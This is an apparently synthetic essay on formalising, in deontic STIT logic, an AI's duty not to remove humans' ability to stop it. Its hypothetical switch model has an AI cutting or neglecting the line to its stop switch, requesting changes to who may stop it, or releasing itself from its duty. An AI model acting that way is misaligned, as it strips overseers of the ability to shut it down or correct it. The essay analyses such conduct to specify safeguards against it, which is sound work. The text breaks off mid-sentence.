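# The obligation of an AI not to take away human abilities, in deontic STIT logic

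## Choice, ability and obligation in the logic of "seeing to it that"

The rule that an AI must not take away people's ability to stop or correct it is an obligation on one agent about the abilities of others. Philosophers and computer scientists can express such rules in STIT logic, a family of formal languages named after the phrase "seeing to it that". Its formulas describe what an agent's choice guarantees. Deontic versions (from the Greek word for duty) can also express what the agent ought to choose.

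A formal language is useful here because the rule contains two negations, and English allows them in several positions, each with a different meaning. "The AI must make sure that people are able to stop it" requires more than "The AI must not make people unable to stop it". If a storm cuts the cable to the stop button and the AI stands by, it has broken the first rule but not the second. "The AI need not make people unable to stop it" hardly restrains the AI. Not stopping the AI also differs from being unable to stop it. If an AI is so useful that nobody wants to switch it off, it has changed what people do, but their ability to switch it off may be exactly what it was. Discussing the related question of whether a person could have done otherwise, Belnap (1991) complained in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* that without a logic of this sort "one runs out of places to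 put a negation".

### A short history

Around 1100, Anselm of Canterbury analysed doing as making something so or making something not so. By Belnap's account, nobody took this up until the twentieth century, when modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, revived. The modern need for a logic of agency came from law and ethics. In 1957 Stig Kanger wrote a formula that reads "ought (Y sees to it that ...)", in which agency was not yet separate from the ought. Brian Chellas gave the first explicit semantics for a "sees to it that" operator in 1969, in a study of imperatives, and in 1986 Franz von Kutschera set out nearly all the ideas on which the later theory rests.

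Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff named STIT and set out its research programme in a series of papers that began in 1988. Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, simplified the operator and used it to study omission, ability and obligation. Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, proposed an operator for what an agent ought to do. In his book *Agency and deontic logic*, Horty (2001) argued that what an agent ought to do differs from what ought to be the case about the agent's actions. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, credit that book with making deontic STIT a field of study in its own right.

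### Moments, histories and choices

STIT logic represents time as a branching tree. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca 2023) sets out the standard definitions at length. A moment is a point in the tree with a single past and more than one possible future. A history is a path through the whole tree, representing one complete course of events. Several histories usually pass through the same moment, so a sentence is true or false only relative to both a moment and a history. For example, "The job will finish" can be true now on one history and false on another.

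In this picture, an agent acts by narrowing down which histories remain. At every moment, the model divides the histories passing through it, for each agent, into non-overlapping sets that together cover them all. Each set is one of the agent's choices. An agent may have only one choice, which leaves every history open. Belnap remarks that this certainly describes us when we are asleep. A choice can never separate two histories that still share a later moment, so nobody can choose today between histories that divide only tomorrow.

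None of this requires a choice to be conscious. Ramírez Abarca explicitly counts computer programs and robots as possible agents. Belnap was more reluctant, and left computer scientists' logics of action out of his history partly because they use "action" broadly enough to cover programs and starter motors. The formulas require only that the AI have alternatives that leave different histories open, whatever its inner life.

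A small example will serve for all the definitions. An AI is working through a job at night. At the present moment, m, it can continue with the job, or it can send off a request to replace the list of people entitled to stop it. H, the human overseers treated as one agent, can press the stop button or wait. Five histories pass through m:

| | H presses | H waits |
|---|---|---|
| AI continues | h1 | h2, h3 |
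| AI sends the request | h4 | h5 |

The AI's choices are the rows and H's are the columns. The sentence *stop* (the AI is stopped) is true at m on h1 and h4, and *request* (the AI sends the request) is true at m on h4 and h5. The job is done at the next moment only on h2. On h3 a disk fails, and on h1, h4 and h5 the AI does not get far enough to finish the job. The sentence *power* (the electricity is on) is true on all five histories.

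### What a choice guarantees

The basic operators have these truth conditions, for any sentence φ, any agent i, and a moment m on a history h:

- □φ, "φ is settled", is true if φ is true at m on every history through m. ◇φ, "φ is possible", is true if φ is true at m on at least one of them.
- [i]φ, the Chellas operator, is true if φ is true at m on every history in the choice that i makes on h.
- [i dstit]φ, the deliberative operator, is true if [i]φ is true and φ is false at m on at least one history through m.
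- Xφ, "next φ", is true if φ is true at the following moment of h. This assumes that time moves in steps.

Suppose the AI sends the request and H waits, so that the history is h5. Then [AI]*request* is true, because *request* holds on both histories in that row. [AI dstit]*request* is also true, because *request* fails on h1. The two operators give different results for the electricity. The power is on in every history, so [AI]*power* and [H]*power* are both true, but [AI dstit]*power* is false because there is no history where *power* fails. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9*, a set of course notes, gives the example of settled rain, where every agent sees to it that it rains in the Chellas sense but no agent does in the deliberative sense.

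A proposition does not satisfy either operator merely by coming true. On h2 the job will be done at the next moment, so X*done* is true there, but the AI has not seen to it, because its choice to continue also contains h1, where H stops it, and h3, where the disk fails. Even the AI and H together do not guarantee it, since h2 and h3 share a cell.

Each operator is definable from the other, with the help of □ and ◇:

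[i dstit]φ ↔ ([i]φ ∧ ◇¬φ)

[i]φ ↔ ([i dstit]φ ∨ □φ)

The dispute over these operators is less about logical power than about which one should be read as "sees to it that". In *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, Chellas (1992) reconsidered his 1969 operator, a close relative of the one now named after him. He found it "difficult to believe" that agents should be accountable for whatever had to happen anyway. He agreed with Belnap and Perloff that this consequence of his operator was a defect, but disagreed with them about how to fix it.

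An advantage of the Chellas operator [i] is that it obeys the laws of the well-understood modal logic S5, because lying in the same choice is an equivalence relation between histories. In particular, an agent who sees to it that φ and ψ also sees to each of them. The deliberative operator breaks this law. On h5, the AI deliberatively sees to it that the request goes out and the power is on, but not that the power is on. Belnap would not call this a fault. In his example, somebody who makes sure that a wounded man gets a bandage is not thereby responsible for the wound.

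The difference matters a good deal for prohibitions. If an AI is forbidden to see to a loss in the Chellas sense, it violates the prohibition even when the loss would have happened whatever it chose. With the deliberative operator, it violates the prohibition only if the loss was not already inevitable. As Ramírez Abarca stresses, "deliberative" does not mean "deliberate", and an agent can deliberatively see to something without intending or noticing it.

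Belnap and Perloff's original operator, the achievement stit, differs from both because it concerns an earlier choice. An agent now sees to it that φ if a choice the agent made earlier guaranteed that φ would be true at this instant, and φ could otherwise have been false. The operator is therefore better suited to judging an action afterwards than to stating a rule for an AI that is about to choose.

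### Ability and the independence of agents

Ability can be expressed without a new operator. Agent i is able to see to it that φ when i has a choice at this moment that guarantees φ, written ◇[i]φ. In the example, ◇[H]*stop* is true because the column in which H presses contains h1 and h4, and the AI stops on both. The AI is not able to see to it that it stops. It stops on some histories, so ◇*stop* is true, but each of its rows contains a history on which it keeps running.

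◇[i]φ requires that the agent have a choice that guarantees φ, whatever the other agents do at that moment. Ordinary ability is often looser. In *Action theories*, Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018) recall Anthony Kenny's expert dart player, who is able to hit the bullseye in the sense of usually succeeding under normal conditions, and they note that nobody has yet formalised that sense satisfactorily. ◇[i]φ does not, however, require the agent to know which choice would guarantee φ, so Ramírez Abarca calls it causal ability to distinguish it from know-how.

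The meaning of a negation depends on its position in the formula ◇[H]*stop*. ¬◇[H]*stop* means that H cannot stop the AI, while ◇¬[H]*stop* means only that H might not stop it. ◇[H]¬*stop* means that H is able to see to it that the AI goes on running. In the example, the first formula is false, and the other two are true because H can wait.

Once time is included, the position of X also matters. The formula ◇[H]Xφ means that H has a choice now that guarantees φ at the next moment. Herzig and colleagues report that this version of ability matches the one in coalition logic, a separate formalism for what agents and groups can enforce. The formula X◇[H]φ means that at the next moment H will have a choice that guarantees φ. People who can no longer stop an AI have lost this later kind of ability.

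Treating all the overseers as a single agent H is a generous simplification. In STIT logic, a group's choice is the intersection of its members' individual choices. In the Ruhr University Bochum notes, neither a student nor a professor can alone see to it that a seminar goes well, but together they guarantee it if the student studies and the professor prepares. H therefore has every ability that the overseers would have if they acted together, including abilities that none of them has alone.

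All standard STIT logics add one condition on how the choices of different agents fit together. Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, explain it with an image they take from the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory. Arrange the outcomes in a rectangular grid and let one agent pick the row and the other the column. What happens stands where the two meet. Independence of agents says that every cell is filled, so three choices for one agent and four for the other give twelve combinations, all of them possible. As a formula, for two different agents i and j:

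(◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[j]ψ) → ◇([i]φ ∧ [j]ψ)

If each agent is able to see to something, both can do so at once. The table above meets this condition because each of its four cells contains at least one history.

Independence has apparent counterexamples. Herzig and colleagues imagine two people in front of a door too narrow for both. Each can go through if the other stays put, but they cannot go through together. They consider independence acceptable as a principle about choosing or trying, but less acceptable as a principle about acting. That reading fits the AI in the example, which on h1 chooses to continue but is cut off anyway.

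Belnap and Perloff concede less. In their case, taken from *The Three Musketeers*, Porthos can use the friends' few coins to repay a debt and Athos can use them to buy meals, but there is not enough money for both. They argue that this description is inconsistent if the choices are truly simultaneous. Once Porthos is able to guarantee that the debt gets paid, Athos has no choice that by itself guarantees the meals, because he needs Porthos to hold back. They add that a real counterexample would have to be as strange as the correlated particles of quantum mechanics. Their answer seems right for "able" in the strict sense of ◇[i]φ, but it creates a problem for the rule about AI, because it means that no choice of the AI can block H's use of an ability at the moment when H has it.

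### Obligation as a selection of choices

An obligation operator also requires marking some of an agent's choices as permitted. Oφ, indexed to the AI, is then true if φ holds on every history in the AI's permitted choices. Lyon and van Berkel require that at least one choice be permitted, and that if any history in a choice is permitted, the whole choice is. If continuing is the only permitted choice in the example, O¬*request* is true, because no request goes out on h1, h2 or h3. O*stop* is false, because the AI keeps running on h2 and h3.

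The condition about whole choices limits the operator to what the agent can do. If the marking instead picked out the best histories, and the best outcome were for the job to get done, it would select only h2. But the AI cannot choose h2 by itself, only the row that contains h2 along with h1 and h3. We could still say that the job ought to be done by morning, but it would be odd to say that the AI ought to guarantee it. Horty insisted on this distinction between what ought to be and what an agent ought to do in 2001.

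The operator O lets us write the different wordings of the rule as different formulas. Suppose both of the AI's choices are permitted. Then ¬O[AI]*request* is true, since the AI has no duty to send the request, but O¬[AI]*request* is false, since nothing forbids sending it. Having no duty to do something is therefore weaker than having a duty not to do it.

When φ also depends on H, not guaranteeing φ differs from guaranteeing ¬φ. O¬[AI]¬*stop* forbids the AI to guarantee that it keeps running, and in the example the AI complies whichever row it picks, because H can stop it in either. O[AI]*stop* requires the AI to guarantee that it stops, which neither row does. A careless translation of the same English sentence could produce either formula.

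This leaves open where the marking comes from. Lyon and van Berkel give the example of two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other on a two-lane road. They avoid a collision if both keep left or both keep right, so safety alone cannot select between these outcomes. British traffic law does, because it permits only keeping left. In his 1996 paper, Horty instead derives the selection from the value of the histories, using a dominance ordering adapted from decision theory.

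Belnap and Perloff hold that an obligation is always an obligation to see to something, which restricts what may follow the O. The formula ¬[AI]φ expresses only the absence of an action, so on their view it cannot be the content of a duty. They conjecture that a prohibition on seeing to φ is an obligation to refrain from seeing to φ, which they define as seeing to it that one does not see to φ.

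## Why the obligation must concern later abilities

Independence of agents means that no choice of the AI can block what people are able to do at the same moment. The AI therefore cannot take away their ability to stop it at that moment, and a rule against doing so would forbid something impossible. This holds for every version of the rule that concerns only the moment at which the AI chooses. To forbid anything the AI could do, the rule has to concern what people will be able to do later.

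### Two formulas that are never true

Suppose we write the forbidden act as [AI dstit]¬◇[H]*stop*, so that the AI's present choice guarantees that H is unable to stop it. ◇[H]*stop* is true when some history through the moment belongs to a choice of H that guarantees *stop*, and whether such a history exists does not depend on which history we are on. In the example of the job at night, ◇[H]*stop* is true even on h2, h3 and h5, where H waits. So ◇[H]*stop* and its negation each have the same truth value on every history through a moment. But [AI dstit]φ is true only if φ is true on the current history and false on some other history through the moment, so [AI dstit]¬◇[H]*stop* is never true.

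Khaitovich (2022), in *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, treats "is able to see to it that" as an operator in its own right and makes this fact one of its axioms. In the notation used here, the axiom gives:

◇[H]*stop* → □◇[H]*stop*

With the Chellas operator, which lets every agent see to whatever is settled, [AI]¬◇[H]*stop* can be true, but it is equivalent to ¬◇[H]*stop*. So is [H]¬◇[H]*stop*, which means that the overseers see to their own inability. The prohibition O¬[AI]¬◇[H]*stop* therefore cannot guide a choice. As long as H has the ability, the AI complies whatever it does. Once H has lost the ability because a storm has cut the cable, every choice would count as a violation, and the obligation is false whichever choices are marked as permitted.

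Perhaps the rule should mention the act of stopping instead of the ability. The formula [AI dstit]¬[H dstit]*stop* means that the AI guarantees that H does not stop it. Its content does vary from history to history, since H stops the AI on h1 and h4 and on no others, so the argument about constant truth values does not apply. The formula is still never true, this time because of independence:

1. Suppose it is true at m on some history, and let K be the AI's choice there. Then [H dstit]*stop* is false on every history in K.
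2. The deliberative operator also requires a history through m on which [H dstit]*stop* is true. Let L be H's choice on that history.
3. [H dstit]*stop* is then true on every history in L, because these histories all belong to the same choice of H.
4. By independence, K and L share at least one history. On that history [H dstit]*stop* would have to be both true and false.

In the table for the job at night, the column in which H presses the button crosses both of the AI's rows. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, derive the crucial step as a formula for any two agents. For the AI and H it reads:

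◇[H]φ → ¬[AI]¬[H]φ

If H is able to guarantee φ, no choice of the AI rules out that H does so.

Some descriptions of independence seem to support the sceptic even more strongly. Boudou and Lorini (2018), in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, explain it as meaning that agents "can never be deprived of choices" by the choices of others. Broersen and Meyer (2014), in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, say that it expresses freedom of choice, because one agent's choice cannot impair another's capacity to choose. If the logic already gives everyone this freedom, an obligation seems to have nothing left to protect.

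But "never" is stronger than the condition it is used to explain. Boudou and Lorini's formal condition compares the choices that agents have at one moment at a time. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) states this restriction explicitly, saying that one agent's actions leave open the choices available to any other agent "at the same moment". The condition does not concern the choices that an agent will have at the next moment.

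### Making another agent act, or keeping one from acting

The sceptic's second formula has a mirror image. Could an AI guarantee that people do stop it? Belnap and Perloff show that it could not, because no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something. They credit the result to Chellas and prove it for their achievement stit, which traces a present fact back to an earlier choice. Their example is Queen Anne, who in *The Three Musketeers* sees to it that d'Artagnan retrieves her diamonds. Suppose a choice of hers really guaranteed that he saw to it. His own choice came later than hers, earlier, or at the same moment:

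- If it came later, her choice had already guaranteed that he would have the diamonds, and nothing was left for him to bring about.
- If it came earlier, he had already done his part whatever she chose, so her choice made no difference to it.
- If it came at the same moment, independence allows her choice to combine with any of his, including one by which he does not see to it.

*Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* (Sergot 2021) lists the corresponding law for the deliberative operator, ¬[i dstit][j dstit]φ for any two distinct agents. With the Chellas operator, the nested formula can be true, but only trivially. Balbiani and colleagues show that [i][j]φ is equivalent to □φ, so a logic with at least two agents could drop □ and use the nested formula instead.

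Chellas found it "bizarre" to deny that one agent can see to it that another sees to something, and suggested re-examining the independence condition and perhaps dropping it. Belnap and Perloff agree with him about everyday speech but keep the condition. On their analysis, the Queen's order guarantees only that d'Artagnan is obliged to fetch the diamonds, and other such cases are either forced choices or guarantees of a high probability. Their view on this point suits the rule about AI, because an AI could not fulfil a duty to guarantee that people press the stop button, but it might still fulfil a duty to leave them able to press it.

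Dropping independence would not answer the sceptic. Sergot calls the condition a technical requirement that is easy to avoid, and gives an example without it in which two agents can each move or stay but cannot both move at once. An agent who moves then guarantees that the other does not, so a formula of the form [AI dstit]¬[H dstit]*stop* can be true. But the formula about ability, [AI dstit]¬◇[H]*stop*, still cannot be true, because the proof of its impossibility does not use independence.

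Protecting human control is also a reason to keep the independence condition. Without it, ◇[H]*stop* could be true even though the AI had a choice that excluded H's pressing the button, so people would count as able to stop the AI only because it had not yet made that choice. Sergot quotes the logician Ming Xu, who defends independence on the grounds that a possible choice should be a real alternative whose realisation is exclusively up to the agent. Overseers need this kind of ability, and ◇[H]*stop* expresses it only if independence holds.

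Another of Belnap and Perloff's examples points to the solution. Count de Wardes sees to it that Madame Bonacieux does not keep a rendezvous by kidnapping her. They represent this as [α stit: ¬[β stit: Q]], where α is the count, β is Madame Bonacieux and Q is that she keeps the rendezvous, and they call it "a common enough occurrence". The formula has the same form as the sceptic's second formula, with the achievement stit in place of the deliberative one. It can be true because the kidnapping comes before her choice. If the count leaves her alone, she can later choose whether to go, but if he seizes her, she never has that choice. If they had chosen simultaneously, the argument about rows and columns would apply, and his choice to seize her could not have excluded her choice to go.

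They contrast this with a case in which Madame Bonacieux sees to it that d'Artagnan does not follow her. She cannot hold him back and only forbids him to follow, so if he stays behind, he does so by his own doing. An AI is in her position if it asks its overseers not to press the button, but in the count's if it cuts the line before they reach the button.

### The switch model

The order of choices also determines how the dispute about the musketeers' coins bears on the rule. Belnap and Perloff defend independence only for simultaneous choices, and they say that if Porthos chooses first, what Athos can see to is not independent of Porthos's choice. If Porthos repays the debt at noon, Athos cannot buy a meal at dinner time, though he could have if Porthos had kept the coins. Neither man ever blocks a choice that the other has at that moment, yet Porthos has plainly taken away Athos's ability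 to buy dinner.

To give the AI rule the same structure, let the AI choose at a moment m1 and let H's turn come at the next moment. At m1 the AI can keep the line to the stop switch or cut it. H has only one choice at m1, which leaves every history open. If the AI keeps the line, the next moment is m2, where H can press the switch or wait. If it cuts the line, the next moment is m3, where H has no choice that stops the AI. From m2 and m3 on, the AI has only one choice. This gives three histories:

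| History | AI at m1 | Next moment | H at the next moment | *stop* at the next moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | keeps the line | m2 | presses | true |
| k2 | keeps the line | m2 | waits | false |
| c | cuts the line | m3 | cannot stop the AI | false |

Two abbreviations make the rule easier to write:

KEEP = X◇[H]*stop* (at the next moment, H will be able to stop the AI)

LOSS = X¬◇[H]*stop* (at the next moment, H will be unable to stop the AI)

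Every history has exactly one next moment, so LOSS is the negation of KEEP.

At m2, H has a choice that contains only k1, and *stop* is true on k1. So ◇[H]*stop* is true at m2 on both k1 and k2. At m3, ◇[H]*stop* is false. At m1, therefore, KEEP is true on k1 and k2, and LOSS is true on c. The AI's choice to cut the line contains only c, so it guarantees LOSS. LOSS is not settled at m1, because it is false on k1. Both parts of the deliberative operator's truth condition hold, so [AI dstit]LOSS is true at m1 on c.

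The sceptic may suspect that the model breaks some rule of STIT logic. Boudou and Lorini's conditions for discrete time provide a check:

- Independence holds at every moment. At m1 H has a single choice, which overlaps with both of the AI's. At m2 the AI has a single choice, which overlaps with both of H's. Only one history passes through m3.
- No agent chooses between undivided histories. The histories k1 and k2 still share m2, and at m1 they lie together in the AI's choice to keep the line.
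- The choice of a group is the intersection of its members' choices, which is how we compute the joint choices of the AI and H.
- Time moves in steps without end, provided that each history continues past the moments in the table. We can let it do so with one choice for each agent at every later moment.

Boudou and Lorini use a different convention, in which the truth of a basic sentence depends only on the moment. In their system the effect of H's pressing would therefore appear one step later, and we would write X*stop* instead of *stop*.

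Adding obligation causes no difficulty either. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) combines obligation with time and keeps both independence and the condition on undivided histories. In the switch model, let keeping the line be the only permitted choice at m1. Then O¬[AI dstit]LOSS is true, and the AI would violate it by cutting the line.

The sceptic's proof about present abilities does not apply to later ones, because X refers to the next moment. At any one moment ◇[H]*stop* has a fixed truth value, but the AI's choice at m1 decides whether m2 or m3 comes next, and the value differs between them. The X must come before ◇[H], because ◇[H]X*stop* still describes a present ability, so [AI dstit]¬◇[H]X*stop* is never true.

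The argument depends on giving the AI and H separate moments. If both acted in a single moment, the AI would keep or cut, H would press or wait, and the combination of cutting and pressing would be missing, which violates independence. Sergot discusses a similar case, in which a man on a high building can jump or not, and an onlooker may scream if he jumps but does not scream otherwise. Modelled as a single step, this story has only three of the four combinations. Sergot notes that the same three also fit a reversed story, in which a scream always triggers a jump, so we cannot tell from the one-step model whose action depends on whose. The one-step switch model has the same problem, because it would also fit a story in which H's pressing prevents the AI from cutting the line. When Sergot divides the step into two moments, independence holds at each, and the two stories become different trees.

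He does not think this solves every problem. People sometimes model sequential actions as simultaneous, and he thinks one should not want independence in those cases. But the rule about AI depends on the order of events. If a model has the AI disable a switch and H use it in the same step, it omits which came first, so we can't tell whether the AI took anything from H.

### What the AI takes

In both histories, k2 and c, nobody stops the AI and it keeps running. They differ only in whether H could have stopped it at the next moment, and the rule depends on this difference alone.

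H does not have to lose all its choices at m3 either. If we added a choice there between pushing the dead button and leaving it, LOSS would still be true at m1 on every history that begins with the cut, because neither choice guarantees *stop*. Broersen and Meyer distinguish freedom of choice from freedom of action, and hold that a logic needs to represent the agents' own viewpoint to tell choosing, acting and failing apart. In this variant of the model, the people at m3 can still choose to push the button, but they have no choice that guarantees *stop*.

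LOSS does not require that people had the ability before, although "take away" usually implies this in English. At m1 in the switch model, H has no choice that would stop the AI, either then or at the next moment, so ◇[H]*stop* and ◇[H]X*stop* are both false there. The AI takes away an ability that H would have had next. An AI that prevents engineers from installing a stop switch can therefore see to LOSS, as can one that cuts an existing line. This seems a reasonable extension of the rule, since people who never get the switch are no better off than people who lose it.

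The formulas also show when an ability is safe. Suppose H has a choice now that guarantees KEEP, for instance by posting a guard on the line whom the AI cannot get past. If the AI also had a choice that guaranteed LOSS, independence would allow both agents to make these choices together, and H would be both able and unable to stop the AI at the next moment. Therefore:

◇[H]KEEP → ¬◇[AI]LOSS

The AI can see to the loss only if people cannot secure their next ability by themselves and depend on the AI not to take it away. Athos was in that position before dinner. The reverse does not hold, because an AI may be unable to cause the loss for reasons unrelated to any safeguard.

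This result has an awkward consequence when people can stop the AI at the very moment when it cuts the line. Suppose H has a second button that works at m1, and suppose that once the AI has stopped it stays stopped. Then at the next moment *stop* is already settled, and H trivially has a choice that guarantees it in the Chellas sense. So H can secure KEEP by pressing the second button at m1. It follows that the AI does not see to LOSS by cutting the line, even if H waits and is helpless from then on. Most people would call that a violation. One repair is to forbid the AI to guarantee the loss in case nobody stops it now:

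O¬[AI dstit](¬*stop* → LOSS)

In the version with two buttons, cutting the line violates this prohibition. If H presses at m1, the AI stops, and if H waits, LOSS is true, so the conditional holds either way once the line is cut. The conditional was not settled, because it is false on the histories where the AI keeps the line and H waits. In the original switch model, *stop* is false on every history at m1, so the longer formula is equivalent to the shorter one there. Another repair is to divide time more finely, so that the AI and H never act at the same moment.

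An alternative rule would forbid the AI to guarantee that people will not stop it, whether or not they keep the ability to do so. For the next moment, this rule forbids almost the same choices as a rule against removing the ability. Nobody can choose between histories that still share the next moment, so any choice of the AI that leaves a next moment open leaves open every history through it. If H stops the AI on none of those histories, then H has no choice at that moment that would stop an AI that might otherwise continue. So unless the AI is going to stop anyway, it can guarantee that people will not stop it at the next moment only by seeing to it that they cannot. Threats and persuasion leave people able to press the switch, so they are never a guarantee in this sense.

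## The view that the obligation is a constraint on permitted choices

In the switch model, O¬[AI dstit]LOSS is true because we marked keeping the line as the AI's only permitted choice. We gave no reason for the marking, and on the simplest view of the rule it needs none. A legislature, company or programmer decides which choices the AI may make, as British law requires cyclists to keep left. The AI meets its obligation by making only those choices, and nobody has to work out how good or bad the outcomes are.

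### The logic of permitted choices

Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, develop a logic of this kind. It has an operator for the next moment, so it can express LOSS and KEEP directly. Each agent has its own obligation operator, on the grounds that legal duties fall on particular agents, often whatever others do at the same time. The marking of permitted choices has to meet three conditions, each with a matching axiom:

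- The agent may make at least one of its choices. It therefore never has contradictory duties: Oφ → ¬O¬φ.
- Permission covers whole choices, so whatever ought to hold is something the AI ought to see to: Oφ → O[AI]φ.
- The moment fixes what the agent may do, so the permissions are the same on every history through it: Oφ → □Oφ.

Rong and Ding defend keeping permissions fixed across histories that still share a moment. An agent cannot tell these histories apart, they argue, so it would be unreasonable to impose different duties in different ones. As a result, nothing anyone does now can change the AI's present duty.

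The axioms do not limit how duties change over time, so O¬[AI dstit]LOSS may be true today and false tomorrow. A standing rule is therefore written as □G′O¬[AI dstit]LOSS, where G′φ means that φ holds now and at every later moment of the history.

Rong and Ding prove that their axioms are complete, which means that every formula true throughout all such models follows from them, and that the logic is decidable. If a formula can be true at all, it is true in a finite structure whose size is at most doubly exponential in the formula's length, so a program can search all the candidates. In principle, a company could therefore have a computer check whether a rulebook containing the prohibition is consistent and what else follows from it, but a search of that size is impractical for all but very short formulas. Rong and Ding call the resulting bound on memory very rough and expect other methods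 to give a better one.

The earlier temporal logic of van Berkel and Lyon puts essentially the same conditions on permitted choices. They wanted to avoid committing to any one way of assigning utilities, because each has advantages and drawbacks and together they raise several puzzles. Their language can express "always in the future" and "always in the past", but it has no operator for "next". The closest it can get to LOSS is "people will never again be able to stop the AI", which an AI that disables the switch for an hour would not have brought about. Van Berkel and Lyon left open whether their logic is decidable. They showed that one can add utilities to one of their models, and derive the obligations from those utilities, without changing which formulas are true. One therefore cannot tell from the formulas alone whether the marking of choices as permitted was stipulated or derived from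 the value of outcomes.

Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, tested van Berkel and Lyon's logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The software proved most of the axioms and refuted none, but its model finder could not produce a model to confirm that they are consistent. Lawniczak concluded that the logic presumably has only infinite models. The logic's conditions on time support this, because every moment has a later one and time never loops back. Histories in Rong and Ding's logic are also infinite, but their decidability proof shows how to search for finite substitutes.

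### A third choice: neglect

So far the AI has had two choices at m1. Suppose it is also responsible for maintaining the line and can neglect it. If it does, the line may fail or hold, and neither the AI nor H determines which.

| AI at m1 | Next moment | Histories | Can H stop the AI at the next moment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the line | m2 | k1, k2 | yes |
| cuts the line | m3 | c | no |
| neglects the line, and it holds | m4 | n1, n2 | yes |
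| neglects the line, and it fails | m5 | n3 | no |

On n3 the overseers end up as helpless as on c. The AI lets this loss happen, but its choice to neglect the line doesn't guarantee it, because that choice also contains n1 and n2, where the line holds. So [AI dstit]LOSS is false at m1 on n3.

With three choices, at least one of them permitted, there are seven possible markings. They let us compare three ways of writing the rule:

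| Formula | Meaning | Markings that make it true | May the AI neglect the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O KEEP | The AI ought to guarantee that people will be able to stop it | Only the one that permits keeping the line and nothing else | No |
| O¬[AI dstit]LOSS | The AI ought not to guarantee the loss | The three that do not permit cutting | Yes, if the marking permits it |
| ¬◇[AI dstit]LOSS | The AI has no power to guarantee the loss | None, because the AI can cut the line | Yes, in a model without cutting, if the marking permits it |

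O KEEP entails the plain prohibition, O¬[AI dstit]LOSS. If KEEP is true on every permitted history, LOSS is false on all of them, and no agent can guarantee something false. The AI's lack of power to guarantee LOSS, ¬◇[AI dstit]LOSS, also entails the plain prohibition, because if the AI does not guarantee LOSS on any history, it does not do so on any permitted history.

No other entailments hold among the three formulas. If the marking permits both keeping and neglecting the line, the plain prohibition is true but O KEEP is false. If it permits only keeping the line, the plain prohibition and O KEEP are both true, but the AI still has the power to cut the line. If we delete cutting from the model and permit the two remaining choices, the AI has no power to guarantee the loss, but O KEEP is false. An engineer who makes the line impossible to cut therefore ensures that the AI obeys the plain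 prohibition, but people may still lose the switch because n3 remains possible.

The plain prohibition seems too lenient, since an AI that would run longer without the switch could comply by letting the line decay. The obligation O KEEP seems too strict. If even a well-kept line fails once in a million nights, no choice guarantees KEEP, and the formula is false under every marking.

Treating the rule as a bare constraint offers a middle option, because a choice can be marked as forbidden whatever it guarantees. The rule-maker can forbid neglect by name. Let *neglect* be true on n1, n2 and n3. Then O¬*neglect* rules out the choice to neglect the line, even if a well-kept line sometimes fails too. Maintenance rules usually take this form. They require an inspection every night, for example, but do not require that nothing ever break. The drawback is that somebody has to think of each kind of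 neglect in advance.

### Duty and power

The difference between O¬[AI dstit]LOSS and ¬◇[AI dstit]LOSS resembles a distinction in legal theory. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained in the 1910s that lawyers used words like "right" and "power" imprecisely, and he analysed legal relations into eight basic kinds. Rong and Ding call four of these, including duties and claims, static because they specify what the law requires or permits. The other four are dynamic and concern the power, or lack of power, to change the static ones. For instance, the owner of a phone has a claim that her neighbour not sell it, and she has the power to end that claim by giving him the phone.

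A duty not to do something leaves the power to do it in place. By "power" Hohfeld meant legal power. Rong and Ding report that he distinguished it from the physical power to perform the acts that have legal consequences. ◇[AI dstit]LOSS, however, expresses physical power. In the night job example, the AI can request a new list of the people entitled to stop it. It might have a duty not to send the request, it might be physically unable to send it, or the request might arrive but change nothing because the AI has no authority over the list. The AI lacks a power in Hohfeld's sense only in the last case. He called this lack a disability, and the matching position of the people it protects an immunity.

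Overseers need an immunity of this kind as well as the prohibition. Write DUTY for O¬[AI dstit]LOSS. The immunity is then:

¬◇[AI dstit]X¬DUTY

The AI has no choice that guarantees its own release from the duty at the next moment, unless the duty was going to lapse anyway. Without this immunity, the AI could release itself today and cut the line tomorrow without ever doing anything forbidden. The operator X is needed for the same reason as in LOSS.

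### A power to release the AI

People may sometimes want the AI to cut the line, for example to replace a worn cable. For this they need a power to release it from its duty. Rong and Ding express an agent's power to bring about φ as ◇[a]Xφ, which gives:

◇[H]X¬DUTY

Adding a moment m0 before m1 models this. At m0 the AI has only one choice, while H can sign a release or withhold it. If H withholds it, the next moment is m1, where the AI may only keep the line. If H signs, the next moment offers the AI the same three choices with the same results, but cutting the line is now also permitted. DUTY is false there because a permitted choice guarantees LOSS. H's choice to sign therefore guarantees X¬DUTY.

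H can also guarantee that the duty continues, by withholding the release. By independence, it follows that the AI cannot free itself:

◇[H]XDUTY → ¬◇[AI]X¬DUTY

The reasoning is the same as for ◇[H]KEEP → ¬◇[AI]LOSS. So overseers who can keep the duty in force by their own choice already have the immunity.

What exactly does the release permit? Rong and Ding point out an ambiguity in Hohfeld's "privilege", the freedom to do something, that matters here. On one reading, a privilege to bring about φ means having no duty to see to ¬φ. On the other, it means that one may see to φ. If φ is LOSS, the formulas are:

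- ¬O[AI]¬LOSS, which is equivalent to ¬O KEEP. The AI need not guarantee that people keep the ability.
- ¬O¬[AI]LOSS. The AI may guarantee that they lose it.

If H signs a form that permits neglect but not cutting, the first formula is true at the next moment and the second is false. If an overseer tells the AI "You don't have to look after the line tonight", the AI still should not cut it.

The timing of a release also matters. Suppose H signs at m0 and has second thoughts at the next moment, just as the AI cuts the line. Permissions are fixed at each moment, so a revocation can take effect only one moment later, and the AI has cut the line with permission. H could require a second signature before the duty lapses:

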